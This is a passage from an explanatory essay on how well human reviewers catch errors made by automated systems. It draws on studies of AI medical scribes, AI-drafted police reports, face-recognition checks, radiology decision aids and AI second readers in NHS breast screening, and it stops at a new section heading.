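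A reader can question a wrong word because it is on the page, but to find an omission they have to recall the conversation without a prompt from the text and check that each important point is there. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) give an example in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*. A doctor dictated a prescription for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours "PRN" (as needed). The software dropped "PRN", and neither the professional who corrected the text nor the doctor who signed it put it back. The signed note contained a normal-looking instruction to take the drug every four hours.

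All six scribes compared in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* left something out. Omissions were the most common error at Davis as well, but the doctors there rated only 7 of the 64 omissions at one of the two highest severity levels, compared with 9 of the 41 hallucinations. That may be because most omissions are minor, or because doctors forget the same things the software leaves out.

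An audit in Seoul gives some support to both explanations. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) had six emergency doctors edit the same 50 drafts, which software had produced from electronic records without audio. One draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the doctors removed this, and the least experienced left it in. The audit also found six omissions. Of the 36 relevant notes that the same doctors had written without help, 21 lacked the same item. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the missing items mattered little. It also means that a doctor who checked a draft against their own idea of a complete note would often have missed the gap.

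Five out of six is encouraging, but the result comes from six people's reactions to one invented treatment. Checking was also easier than it is with speech, because the source was text, which a doctor could consult without replaying a conversation.

### How review cut errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent

O'Kane and colleagues cite evidence that human review cut the share of notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. The figures come from Zhou and colleagues, who studied 217 notes that doctors at two US health organisations dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software typed each note, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it, so these were not AI-scribe notes. To find the errors, the researchers made their own transcript of each recording, replaying it at different speeds.

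| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors in total |
|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The number of notes with such an error fell by 121, including a fall of 106 at the transcriptionist's stage. Transcriptionists listen to the recording and leave a marked blank where they cannot make out a word. An AI scribe normally sends its draft straight to the doctor. The doctors in the study roughly halved the number of faulty notes that reached them. But transcriptionists had already removed nine-tenths of the serious errors, so the study cannot show how well a doctor would do with the software's first draft.

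It also contains evidence that some doctors barely read what they signed. Sixteen signed notes still had blanks left by the transcriptionist, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant. A blank is the easiest kind of omission to spot because a mark shows where the word should be.

Careful checkers also miss errors. Two trained annotators compared a sample of the notes with the researchers' transcripts, and each missed about 22 per cent of the errors that the other found.

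### When the reviewer heard the same mistake

Doctors can't rely on memory to catch an error in the notes if they misunderstood the patient during the appointment. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI scribes copy interpreters' errors into their notes. Three medical students played a Spanish-speaking patient, an English-speaking doctor and an interpreter in five scripted appointments containing 20 deliberate interpreting errors. One commercial scribe copied 11 of the errors (55 per cent) into its notes and another copied 12 (60 per cent). Counting some borderline cases more strictly lowers the figures to 45 and 55 per cent.

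Most of the errors that reached the notes were in the patient's words. One scribe carried over 8 of the 10 errors in the patient's words and 3 of the 10 in the doctor's, and the other carried over 10 and 2. In one scene, the patient said that he did not hear well and had ringing in his ear. The interpreter mentioned only the ringing, and one scribe's note stated that he had no other hearing problems. A doctor who spoke no Spanish would have heard only about the ringing, so the note would have matched their memory.

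Sometimes a scribe did better than the interpreter. When the interpreter left out that a child was wheezing, one scribe recovered it from the Spanish. Nobody reviewed the notes in this study, but a doctor relying on memory might well have deleted the wheezing as a hallucination.

A correct note can also hide an error. In another scene, the doctor recommended Tylenol every six hours, but the interpreter told the patient every four. Both notes correctly recorded the doctor's six hours. The patient would have gone home with the wrong instruction, and nothing in the record would have revealed it. Someone who understood both languages could have caught all these errors by listening to the recording.

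### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

Axon's Draft One transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera and drafts a report from the transcript. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), a draft cannot include information that nobody spoke aloud, so the company advises officers to describe what they see as they work. When the software detects that something is missing, it inserts a bracketed prompt that the officer must deal with before submitting the report. These prompts reveal only the omissions that the software detects.

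The recording and its transcript appear beside the draft, so an officer can listen to any doubtful passage. Officers sign a standard statement that they have reviewed the report in detail and believe it to be "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events", but they could honestly sign this without replaying any of the audio.

One good reason for a police report to include what the officer remembers is that whether force was justified can depend on what the officer perceived at the time. Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for police chiefs in Massachusetts, notes in Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* that the language model was not there. But reading the AI-generated draft may alter the officer's memory. According to Engadget's *ACLU highlights the rise of AI-generated police reports*, the ACLU argues that officers should record their own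 memories before an AI-generated account contaminates them.

An officer testing the Draft One software on an old case found an error in its report by going back and listening carefully to the body-camera footage. In the report, someone with a hidden gun had previously threatened a woman's life, but in the footage she said there had been no threats. Australia's ABC News reported the error in October 2026, and Fradella and White (2026) recount it in *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time*.

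Officers who check only text can miss serious errors. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University asked experienced officers to correct prepared reports containing hallucinations, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of the errors, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, which describes the exercise, cautions that it took place in a university and that the officers had no training in editing AI-generated text.

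Someone has to compare a draft with the final report to find out whether the officer corrected it. EFF found in July 2025 that Draft One did not keep the first draft, which disappeared when the officer closed the window. An Axon product manager had said that this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors. Another Axon employee argued that nobody expects an officer using a word processor to save every version. EFF replied that one person writes all those versions, while a Draft One report combines the work of a company's software and an officer. EFF's argument is stronger, because if a report contains a false statement, a court may need to know whether the officer wrote it or failed to notice it.

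Axon says that Draft One's safeguards make its use visible at every stage and keep officers in the loop. That visibility lets a court know that software helped write the report, but not which sentences it wrote. Comparing the draft with the submitted report is technically possible, since Axon (2025) describes a process for assessing the changes between them.

California now requires police agencies to keep the first AI-generated draft of a report for as long as they keep the official report. The governor signed the law, Senate Bill 524, on 10 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Police1. The text in AGORA's *California SB 524* also requires agencies to record who used the software and which footage went into it. The officer must verify that the facts are "true and correct", a stricter standard than matching the officer's recollection. EFF pointed out that Draft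 One, as then designed, did not keep the record departments would need. Axon's May 2026 guide lists an "Original AI-generated draft retention report", which suggests that the company has since added a way to keep drafts.

Utah requires a disclaimer on AI-assisted reports and a certification that the author checked them. A case in Arizona shows why a disclaimer may not be enough. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* reports that court commissioner Daniel Fenzel released a drink-driving suspect because he could not tell how much of the trooper's statement the software had written. A note at the end of the statement said that everything came from the officer's own account, but the court did not have that account.

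### When the reviewer hears the sound

Emergency dispatchers can hear panic in a caller's voice or laboured breathing in the background. In Copenhagen, software transcribed calls live and checked them for signs of cardiac arrest. Blomberg and colleagues tested it in a randomised trial, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2021). The software flagged 5,242 of 169,049 calls, and dispatchers saw the alert for about half of those flagged, chosen at random. The flagged calls included 654 cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93.1 per cent of these when they saw the alert and 90.5 per cent when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

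Across all calls, the software detected 85 per cent of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5 per cent for unaided dispatchers. The alerts helped less than this difference might suggest, because dispatchers recognised most of the flagged arrests anyway. Only about one alert in eight was correct, which also gave dispatchers a reason to trust what they heard over the alerts. Hearing the caller gave them independent evidence, but it did not ensure that they gave the software's warnings the right weight, and they still missed 22 arrests after seeing a correct alert.

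Staff who check gunshot alerts have only a few seconds of noise to judge and no caller to question. ShotSpotter, a system that many US police forces have used, picks up loud bangs through microphones around a city, and software classifies them. Employees at a review centre then listen to the clip, look at a picture of the sound wave and decide, usually within a minute, whether to notify the police. They can recognise a firework that the software has misclassified as a gunshot, which someone who read only the label could not do.

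The reviewers can also turn a rejected sound into an alert. The Associated Press reported that Chicago police arrested Michael Williams over the fatal shooting of a passenger in his car. The software had classified a sound as a firework, and an employee relabelled it as a gunshot. Williams spent almost a year in jail before prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence. The employee may well have been right about the sound, since someone had shot the passenger. But Williams said the shot came from another car, and no one could tell from the clip who had fired.

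## How a machine's answer changes what people perceive

The dispatchers in Copenhagen could hear the caller, and the officer at the van can see both photographs. How useful that access is depends on how well people do the task without help. People are bad at matching strangers' faces, and the difficulty often surprises them.

### Matching faces without help

*Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) tested staff at the Sydney passport office, whose job includes checking people against photographs. The officers compared each student who came to their desk with a photograph of either that student or another who looked similar. They wrongly accepted 14 per cent of the false photographs and wrongly rejected 6 per cent of the true ones. The test was easier than the job in some ways, because the photographs were only days old and the researchers had few students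 to choose lookalikes from, whereas a real impostor can search for the passport of someone they resemble.

The officers also took a standard test with pairs of photographs and scored 79.2 per cent, against 81.3 per cent for the general population. *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* reports that people get up to a fifth of such pairs wrong, even when the photographs are good and evenly lit. Years in the job made no difference to the officers' accuracy. Some scored 100 per cent and others below 70, on a test where guessing would give 50. White and colleagues suggest that officers don't learn from experience because they rarely find out whether a decision was right.

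Choosing a face from a list is harder still. For *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) had software search more than a million Australian passport photographs for the eight faces most like an applicant's. In half the trials, they replaced one of the eight with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to find the applicant or answer that none matched. Untrained people were right in 47.6 per cent of trials, and passport staff who used the software in their daily work were right in 48.1 per cent. Answering "none" every time would have scored 50 per cent, but would have missed every applicant who was there.

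Seven specialist examiners, who investigate suspected fraud, scored 69.1 per cent. They picked the wrong face less often than the others but were just as likely to say that the applicant was absent when the applicant was there. White and colleagues attribute part of the general difficulty to the close lookalikes that such a large search turns up.

### Rare targets, long shifts and a gorilla

In these tests, half or nearly half of the trials contained what the participants were looking for. At work, such targets are much rarer. One estimate puts fraudulent passport applications at 1 in 400. People miss a larger share of targets when they seldom see them. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias users* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger. When half of the pairs showed two different people,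 participants missed about a quarter of the mismatches. When only 10 per cent did, they missed nearly half.

One explanation is that people shift their criterion, which in signal detection theory is the amount of evidence a person requires before giving a particular answer. An officer who has seen fifty genuine passports in a row has good reason to treat the next doubtful one as genuine. This reduces the officer's total errors, but the errors that remain are missed impostors, the people the check is supposed to catch. The same should apply to people who review accurate software. If the software is wrong once in a thousand cases, its errors are rare targets, and they become rarer as the software improves.

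Attention also fades as people keep watch. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* cites studies in which people became considerably worse at spotting mismatched faces over one long session. In *Face matching in a long task*, neither enforced rest nor moving to another desk kept accuracy up.

Even an attentive expert can miss something large and strange. Drew and colleagues inserted a picture of a gorilla, about the size of a matchbox, into a chest scan and asked radiologists to search the scan for lung nodules. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, writes that 83 per cent of them did not report the gorilla, although many had looked directly at it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, a failure to notice something in plain view because a task has directed attention elsewhere. It also affects findings that matter to patients. In another study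 Shin cites, eleven of twelve eye doctors missed signs of iron poisoning when they were asked whether they could rule out a melanoma. The wording of a request can therefore limit what a reviewer notices before any machine has answered.

### Wrong advice on mammograms

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the best-known experiment on what happens when the machine answers first. In that 2023 experiment, 27 radiologists graded mammograms (breast X-rays) after seeing a grade that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggested grade was correct, radiologists at every level of experience graded correctly about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced graded correctly 19.8 per cent of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8 per cent and the most experienced 45.5 per cent.

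These figures do not measure how much harm a real product would do. The AI was simulated, and the researchers decided when it would be wrong. Nobody graded the mammograms without advice, so the drop from 80 per cent combines the benefit of good advice with the damage from bad advice. The radiologists also chose among several grades of suspicion, so a wrong grade was not always a missed cancer. Sánchez treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses to test in practice.

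Wrong advice can mislead a reviewer in three ways. It can draw their attention to one place, so that they see less of everything else. It can make them stop searching early, because they assume the machine has found everything, even when it flagged nothing. It can also change what they believe about something they have examined properly. The 2023 experiment recorded only the final grades, so its results cannot distinguish between the three. A remedy for one may not work for another.

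### Where the eye goes and when the search ends

In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of three radiologists as they looked for nodules on 180 chest X-rays. Boxes marked suspect areas in the first session, and the radiologists read the same X-rays without boxes at least two weeks later. The researchers simulated software with a sensitivity and specificity of 80 per cent, and told the radiologists those figures.

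Radiologists looked at a nodule 1.3 seconds sooner when a box correctly marked it. They also looked at it for longer, and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. Matsumoto and colleagues contrast this with a mammography study by Gommers and colleagues, in which readers with AI support also looked longer at the suspicious areas but covered less of the breast. Whether AI support narrows the search seems to depend on the kind of image and the task.

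One of the three radiologists nevertheless seems to have let the boxes decide the answer. The table shows how often this person was right.

| Type of X-ray | Number | Correct without boxes | Correct with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule, correctly boxed | 96 | 82.3% | 99.0% |
| Nodule, no box anywhere | 12 | 66.7% | 16.7% |
| No nodule, no box | 48 | 64.6% | 97.9% |
| No nodule, false box | 12 | 58.3% | 16.7% |

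With boxes on the screen, this radiologist was almost always right when the boxes were right and usually wrong when they were wrong. Over all the X-rays, the radiologist's sensitivity was 80.8 per cent and specificity was 81.7 per cent, up from 63.3 per cent without the boxes. Both figures nearly matched the boxes' own. A hospital that looked only at the totals would have seen an improvement and missed that the radiologist was no longer correcting most of the software's errors.

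The other two radiologists found slightly more of the unboxed nodules in the session with boxes than in the one without. Three radiologists and twelve X-rays of each kind are too few to show which pattern is typical. All three saw the boxes in their first session, so practice may explain some of the differences.

Matsumoto and colleagues analysed eye movements only for correctly boxed nodules, so their data cannot show whether the radiologist in the table stopped searching when no box appeared, or looked at the unboxed nodules and dismissed them. That radiologist was quick in both sessions, typically taking about five seconds on a correctly boxed nodule, while the other two radiologists took thirteen or more.

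Radiologists can also stop searching early after finding one abnormality, and they become less likely to report a second, an effect known as satisfaction of search. But eye-tracking studies that Shin cites found that they had often looked at the abnormality they didn't report. A first finding supplied by software may have the same effect, but this could not be tested with the chest X-rays because each contained at most one nodule.

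### How a verdict changes a belief

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used a commercial product instead of a simulation. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of an artery, on 20 brain scans. They read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the software's marks and once without. Half of the scans had a false alarm, often a mark on a harmless loop in a blood vessel. When the radiologists had the marks, they had to look at them before the original images.

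Without the software, the three least experienced radiologists rated the places where it would raise false alarms as certainly clear in 19 of 30 readings. When they could see the false alarms, that fell to 7 of 30, and they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of 9. Among the moderately experienced, the number of clear ratings fell from 18 to 14, which could be chance, and among the most experienced it was 19 both times. When radiologists became more suspicious of a spot, they had usually rated it "certainly" clear without the software. Some of that confidence may have come from barely looking at the spot, so the software's marks may have worked partly by drawing attention to it.

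Taking the marks seriously also helped the inexperienced radiologists, who found every aneurysm with the software and only 69 per cent without it. Experience protected radiologists much better here than in the 2023 experiment, perhaps because they can inspect a marked artery and recognise a harmless loop, whereas a suggested grade for a whole mammogram gives them nothing specific to check. But each group had only three people, and the contrast might have been smaller with different participants.

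Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a finding the software had marked, even when they doubted it, because of the possible legal consequences. In that case the software changes the radiologist's decision but not their judgement. Some readers also said the software encouraged complacency. Many assumed it was designed to catch nearly everything and worried little about aneurysms it might miss.

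A machine's answer can also affect how alike two faces seem. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, showed 149 members of the public a picture of an offender and three candidates from a supposed face recognition search. They randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the candidate scored 98 at 4.21 for similarity to the offender, and the candidate scored 84 at 3.20. But when they had to identify the offender, they chose the three candidates about equally often.

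It is unclear from this result whether a high score made the faces look more alike to participants, or whether they raised their ratings only because the score seemed to be good evidence. The effect was too weak to change whom they picked. Information about a candidate's past had more influence on that choice. In a second task, participants most often picked the man whom a randomly assigned note described as having committed similar crimes.

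A machine's answer can also influence professionals. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which researchers secretly shuffled the list of candidate prints that software had produced for fingerprint examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print came first and were more likely to declare it a match, whether or not it was one.

### When reviewers overrule the machine

Reviewers sometimes correct a machine more readily than they correct a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists act as second readers of mammograms from 220 women. The first reader's marks came at random from software or from one of five other radiologists, and the researchers told the second readers the source for a random half of the cases. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that a second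 reader would overturn it were about twice as high if it came from the software.

The radiologists may have scrutinised the software's opinions more closely, as Sossavi and colleagues suggest, but the software's mistakes may also have been easier to spot. Most of the extra corrections were of false alarms, and the second readers dismissed 63 per cent of the software's marks on large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21 per cent of its marks on benign masses. If human first readers seldom marked such deposits, the errors they made would have been harder to correct on average. Telling second readers whether a person or software had gone first raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6 to 19.1 per cent. This is cleaner evidence, because the disclosure did not change the images.

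The second readers had more trouble finding cancers the first reader had missed than dismissing false alarms. Counting human and software first readers together, they dismissed 193 of 394 false alarms but found only 20 of 52 missed cancers. Doctors have the same trouble noticing what an AI-drafted note leaves out. Greater scepticism can also lead to errors, as the second readers rejected 13 of the software's correct marks. The second readers' final answers were less accurate after the software than after a human first reader, mainly because the software raised more false alarms.

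### A blind spot that reviewer and machine share

A second opinion is most useful when its errors differ from those of the first. Shin tested whether AI models given a narrow task overlook the unexpected, as the radiologists overlooked the gorilla. He gave four models 64 written descriptions of scans, each containing a lung nodule and a separate, life-threatening finding, such as air trapped in the chest and compressing a lung. The models mentioned the dangerous finding almost every time when asked to report everything significant, but in between 8 and 53 per cent of cases, depending on the model, when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule.

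A second test was closer to the gorilla experiment. Shin pasted a yellow star or a faint disc onto chest images and asked the models to count the ribs. Two of the four never mentioned either object, though they usually did when asked to describe everything they saw. More capable models did not always do better. In a further test with written cases, GPT-5 never mentioned the dangerous finding when given the narrow task, while Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in at least 83 per cent of cases.

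To the objection that these models were simply following instructions, Shin answers that instructions caused the human failures too, since the radiologists missed the gorilla while doing what someone had asked of them. That answer holds for the patient, because the finding goes unreported in both cases. But the two failures need different remedies. A model that left out the finding would report it when asked an open question about the same case, while a radiologist who never noticed the gorilla would have to look again.

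Suppose a hospital uses software to assess nodules and then asks a radiologist to confirm the assessment. Both are answering a question about nodules, so they may correctly agree about a nodule while neither mentions a collapsed lung. To address this, Shin had a second model reread each case and look for critical findings that the first had omitted. It recovered every omission in 24 cases, and raised a false alert in 3 of 24 cases that had no second finding. The cases were artificial and other AI models scored the answers, so the results may not carry over to a hospital. Shin did not test whether an open question would help a human reviewer as much.

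### Judging before seeing the answer

If seeing the machine's answer first is the problem, reviewers could record their own judgement before they see it. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, used this order with 129 members of the public. Participants saw two faces for two to ten seconds and said whether they showed the same person. They then saw the answer of a simulated system that they knew was right 92.3 per cent of the time, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent, still well below the system's own.

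Accuracy fell on the pairs that the system got wrong. In 138 of 774 such cases, a participant abandoned a correct answer for the system's incorrect one. They did this a third of the time when they had called their first answer a guess, and 6.7 per cent of the time when they had been definite. Writing down a judgement evidently does not make people stick to it. The experiment had no group that saw the verdict first, so it cannot show whether judging first weakened the system's influence. The faces had also disappeared by the time the verdict came up, whereas a reviewer at work could look again after a disagreement.

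A better argument for judging first is that it makes a reviewer's agreement stronger evidence that the machine is right. The radiologist's figures in the table allow a rough comparison. With boxes on the screen, the radiologist accepted the boxes' answer on 142 of the 144 X-rays where it was right and on 17 of the 24 where it was wrong, so agreement multiplied the odds that the boxes were right by only about 1.4. Without boxes, the same radiologist's answers matched the boxes' on 110 of the 144 and on at most 9 of the 24, so agreement multiplied the odds by at least 2. The radiologist was less accurate alone, but agreement was more informative because the boxes had not caused it.

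This is still weaker than corroboration, because the same cases can be difficult for both people and software. Mueller and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to misjudge the same pairs of faces as face recognition software. Judging first is at least practical on a large scale. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) report in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* that radiologists in MASAI, a large randomised trial of AI in Swedish breast screening, read each mammogram before seeing the software's marks.

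### Scores, explanations and training

Software that reports only "match" doesn't show how close the call was. Mueller and colleagues tested whether showing a similarity score would help. Participants judged 160 pairs of faces, only 16 of them mismatched, first without help and then with output from software that was right about every pair. One group saw the software's score and another saw only its verdict. Both groups improved about equally at telling matches from mismatches. But those who saw only verdicts leaned more towards answering "match" and were too confident about the software's closest calls.

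A third group, which saw no software output at all, leaned towards "match" about as much as the verdict group. So the scores probably counteracted this habit, which people form when mismatches are rare. The difference between the score and verdict groups already appeared in the answers they gave before seeing the output for each pair. Asking reviewers to judge first may therefore not remove the software's influence, because their first impression of one case can depend on what the software showed in earlier ones.

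Other experiments found less benefit. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, asked 180 people to find a face in lists of 50 faces, modelled on the system that Italian police use. Showing similarity percentages had no significant effect on accuracy, and neither did telling people to ignore them. When the faces appeared one at a time, people told to ignore the percentages made many more side-by-side comparisons but were no more accurate. Participants had to memorise the face first, so the task depended partly on memory.

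The scores in Mueller's experiment helped indicate which verdicts were borderline, but those in Stewart and Kukucka's were random and still changed people's ratings. A score is therefore worth showing only if it tracks how likely the software is to be wrong. If an organisation does not want reviewers to use a score, hiding it is safer than asking them to disregard it. Hua and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people followed the labels on pairs of faces even after being told to ignore the labels.

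There is less evidence that explanations help. Conti and colleagues recommend AI that shows radiologists the reasons for its output, so that they can weigh its reasoning instead of simply accepting the result, but their article does not test this. The boxes on the chest X-rays were a very basic explanation, since they showed which area had supposedly prompted the alert. The radiologist in the table could check that specific area and still accepted 8 of the 12 false boxes on clear X-rays. A fuller explanation might have given the radiologist grounds for rejecting them, or made them more convincing.

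Training does not reliably solve the problem either. Nearly all the Sydney passport officers had taken a short course on comparing faces feature by feature, yet they did no better than the public. The specialist examiners did much better, but White and colleagues could not tell whether this came from training, discussion with co-workers or natural ability. They recommend choosing staff by testing them, because people differ widely and consistently in this skill.

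People who have been taught about AI can still be misled by its errors. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled doctors trained in AI literacy, though the trial does not show whether they would have done worse without the training. More specific preparation may work better. Before they started, the second readers in the study by Sossavi and colleagues practised on ten cases and read a page about the software's accuracy and common failures. That may be one reason they overruled it so readily, but every reader received the same preparation, so there was no comparison group.

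## When human review adds accuracy and when it removes it

A reviewer who overrules software more often will dismiss more of its false alarms, but also more of its correct alerts. Whether that helps depends on how many of each there are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### The condition for a useful review

Suppose software raises F false alarms and T true alerts. A reviewer clears a share a of the false alarms, as she should, and wrongly clears a share b of the true alerts. Her review improves matters only if:

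a × F × (cost of a false alarm) > b × T × (cost of a miss) + cost of reviewing

In the invented police van example, the officer dismissed 8 of the 10 false alarms, but also 1 of the 9 true alerts. Her review was worthwhile if preventing eight mistaken stops outweighed the harm of missing one person on the list and the time she spent checking all 19 alerts.

The shares a and b depend on the reviewer, but F and T depend on the software and the crowd, so the same reviewer can help in one setting and do harm in another. Suppose a better algorithm raised only one false alarm a day alongside the nine true alerts. If the officer still cleared 80 per cent of false alarms and one true alert in nine, she would prevent an average of 0.8 mistaken stops a day and miss one listed person. Her review would then make things worse unless a mistaken stop did clearly more harm than a miss.

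The condition compares review with acting on every alert. An organisation can also remove false alarms by raising the threshold, which takes up nobody's time, so a reviewer who does no better than a higher threshold adds delay and expense without improving accuracy. At the van, the officer and the higher threshold each left 2 false alarms, but the officer kept 8 hits and the higher threshold kept only 7.

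### Why the reviewer must err on different cases

Suppose software and a reviewer each get 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases wrong. If they get the same 100 cases wrong, the reviewer will agree with every mistake the software makes. If their errors are unrelated, she will be right about 90 of the software's 100 mistakes, but she will also disagree with it on about 90 cases where it was right. If she followed her own view every time, there would still be 100 errors. To improve accuracy, she has to recognise which of the roughly 180 disagreements she is right about, perhaps because she has an earlier scan that the software did not use.

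*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who overlook how much their information overlaps with the AI's, and so count the same evidence twice. If the overlap is severe, the pair never beats the more accurate of the two working alone, however capable the AI is. With less overlap, the pair can do best until the AI reaches some level of capability, beyond which it does better alone. These results depend on people making this mistake, and someone who allowed for the overlap would do better.

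In breast screening, people and software make different errors. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, analysed mammograms from 115,973 women at five screening services of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). They compared the two people who had originally read each mammogram with a mixed pair, made up of the first reader and Google's software. The two human readers flagged 40 cancers that the mixed pair missed. The mixed pair flagged 231 that both human readers had missed, though a flag helps a woman only if someone then recalls her for tests.

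### Arbitration in NHS breast screening

When two readers disagree about a mammogram, further readers decide whether to recall the woman, a step called arbitration. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested how arbitration works when one of the two opinions comes from software. The study used old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres, so the results affected nobody's care. Google made the software, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper.

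The human arm of the study used both readers' original decisions. The AI arm kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with the software's. Then 22 accredited readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases under each centre's rules. One centre arbitrates only disagreements, and the other arbitrates every recommendation to recall. The pairs looked at each woman's current and previous mammograms before seeing the earlier opinions or the software's boxes.

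The table shows what arbitration changed. The "before" figures treat a woman as recalled if either of the first two opinions favoured it.

| | Human arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity before and after arbitration | 91.3%, 96.5% | 88.2%, 96.8% |
| Sensitivity before and after arbitration | 55.7%, 48.0% | 65.4%, 49.2% |
| False recalls avoided | about 2,330 | about 3,860 |
| Cancers no longer recalled | about 56 | about 117 |
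| False recalls avoided per cancer | 42 | 33 |

The last three rows follow from the first two. In the AI arm, specificity rose by 8.6 percentage points among 44,879 women without cancer, and sensitivity fell by 16.2 points among 723 women with it. Arbitration cleared 73 per cent of the false recalls and 25 per cent of the true ones, so it was only about three times as likely to clear a false recall as a true one. It cleared 33 false recalls for every true one because there were about 11 times as many false recalls to begin with.

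Reviewing took considerable reader time. The AI arm needed 5,283 arbitrations, against 3,449 in the human arm, or about 1.4 for each false recall avoided. Warren and colleagues assume that an arbitration takes five times as much reader time as an ordinary reading, so each false recall avoided took the equivalent of about seven ordinary readings. But the software also took over most of the second readings, and on the same assumption total reading time fell by 36 per cent at one centre and 44 per cent at the other.

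### What counts as a missed cancer

The low sensitivity, 49.2 per cent, reflects an unusually long follow-up. The study counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months of the mammogram, which includes the next screening round because the NHS invites women every three years. Of the 723 cancers, the original screening had found 352, another 136 were interval cancers, which came to light between screening rounds, and 235 were found at the next round. After arbitration, the AI arm recalled 92.3 per cent of the women whose cancers the original screening had found, but only 8.8 per cent of those with interval cancers and 8.1 per cent of those whose cancers were found at the next round. Some of the later cancers may have been invisible on the first mammogram, or may not yet have existed.

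The 117 cancers that arbitration removed from the recall list consisted of about 24 that the original screening had caught, 32 interval cancers and 61 found in the next screening round. In the last two groups, the mistake would have deprived women of an earlier diagnosis, but the original human readers had not given them one either.

In 93 of these cases, the software had flagged the woman and the pair of readers overruled it. In the other 24 or so, only the first human reader had wanted to recall her. Warren and colleagues compared the software's boxes with the true location of the cancer in 84 of the 93 cases:

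| What the software had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and at least one wrong area | 20 |
| One cancer, but not another that the woman also had | 4 |
| Only the wrong place | 36 |

The 36 cases arise from how the study scored the software. It counted the software as right if it flagged a woman who had cancer, wherever the box was. A box around a harmless calcium deposit would count as a success if a tumour appeared elsewhere in the breast two years later. Readers who saw nothing suspicious in that box were right about the area they had examined. Tests after a recall might have found the real tumour anyway, but they might also have cleared the marked area and falsely reassured the woman. Leaving out these 36 women raises the ratio from 33 to about 48 false recalls avoided per cancer.

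The other 48 cases are harder to excuse. Earlier mammograms may be part of the explanation, since they were available for three-quarters of the 93 overruled cancers but only about half of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. The software did not use these earlier images. A spot that looks the same as it did three years ago is usually harmless, so the images that helped readers dismiss false alarms may also have led them to dismiss some cancers.

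Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged about 70 more women with cancer than the human arm. After arbitration, the step meant to catch the software's mistakes, the difference was about 9, which could be due to chance. Warren and colleagues conclude that using the software as second reader was no worse than using a person, but did not lead to earlier detection.

Radiologists who arbitrate can also be more reluctant to act on a flag from software than on one from a colleague. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives figures from ScreenTrustCAD, a trial with 54,991 women. In consensus meetings, radiologists recalled 14.2 per cent of the women flagged by one radiologist alone, and 3.4 per cent of those recalled had cancer. They recalled 4.6 per cent of the women flagged by the software alone, and 22 per cent of those recalled had cancer. Recalling more of the software's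 cases and fewer of the radiologists' would probably have found more cancers for the same number of recalls, though the women they didn't recall may have been much less likely to have cancer than those they did.

### Letting software sort the scans

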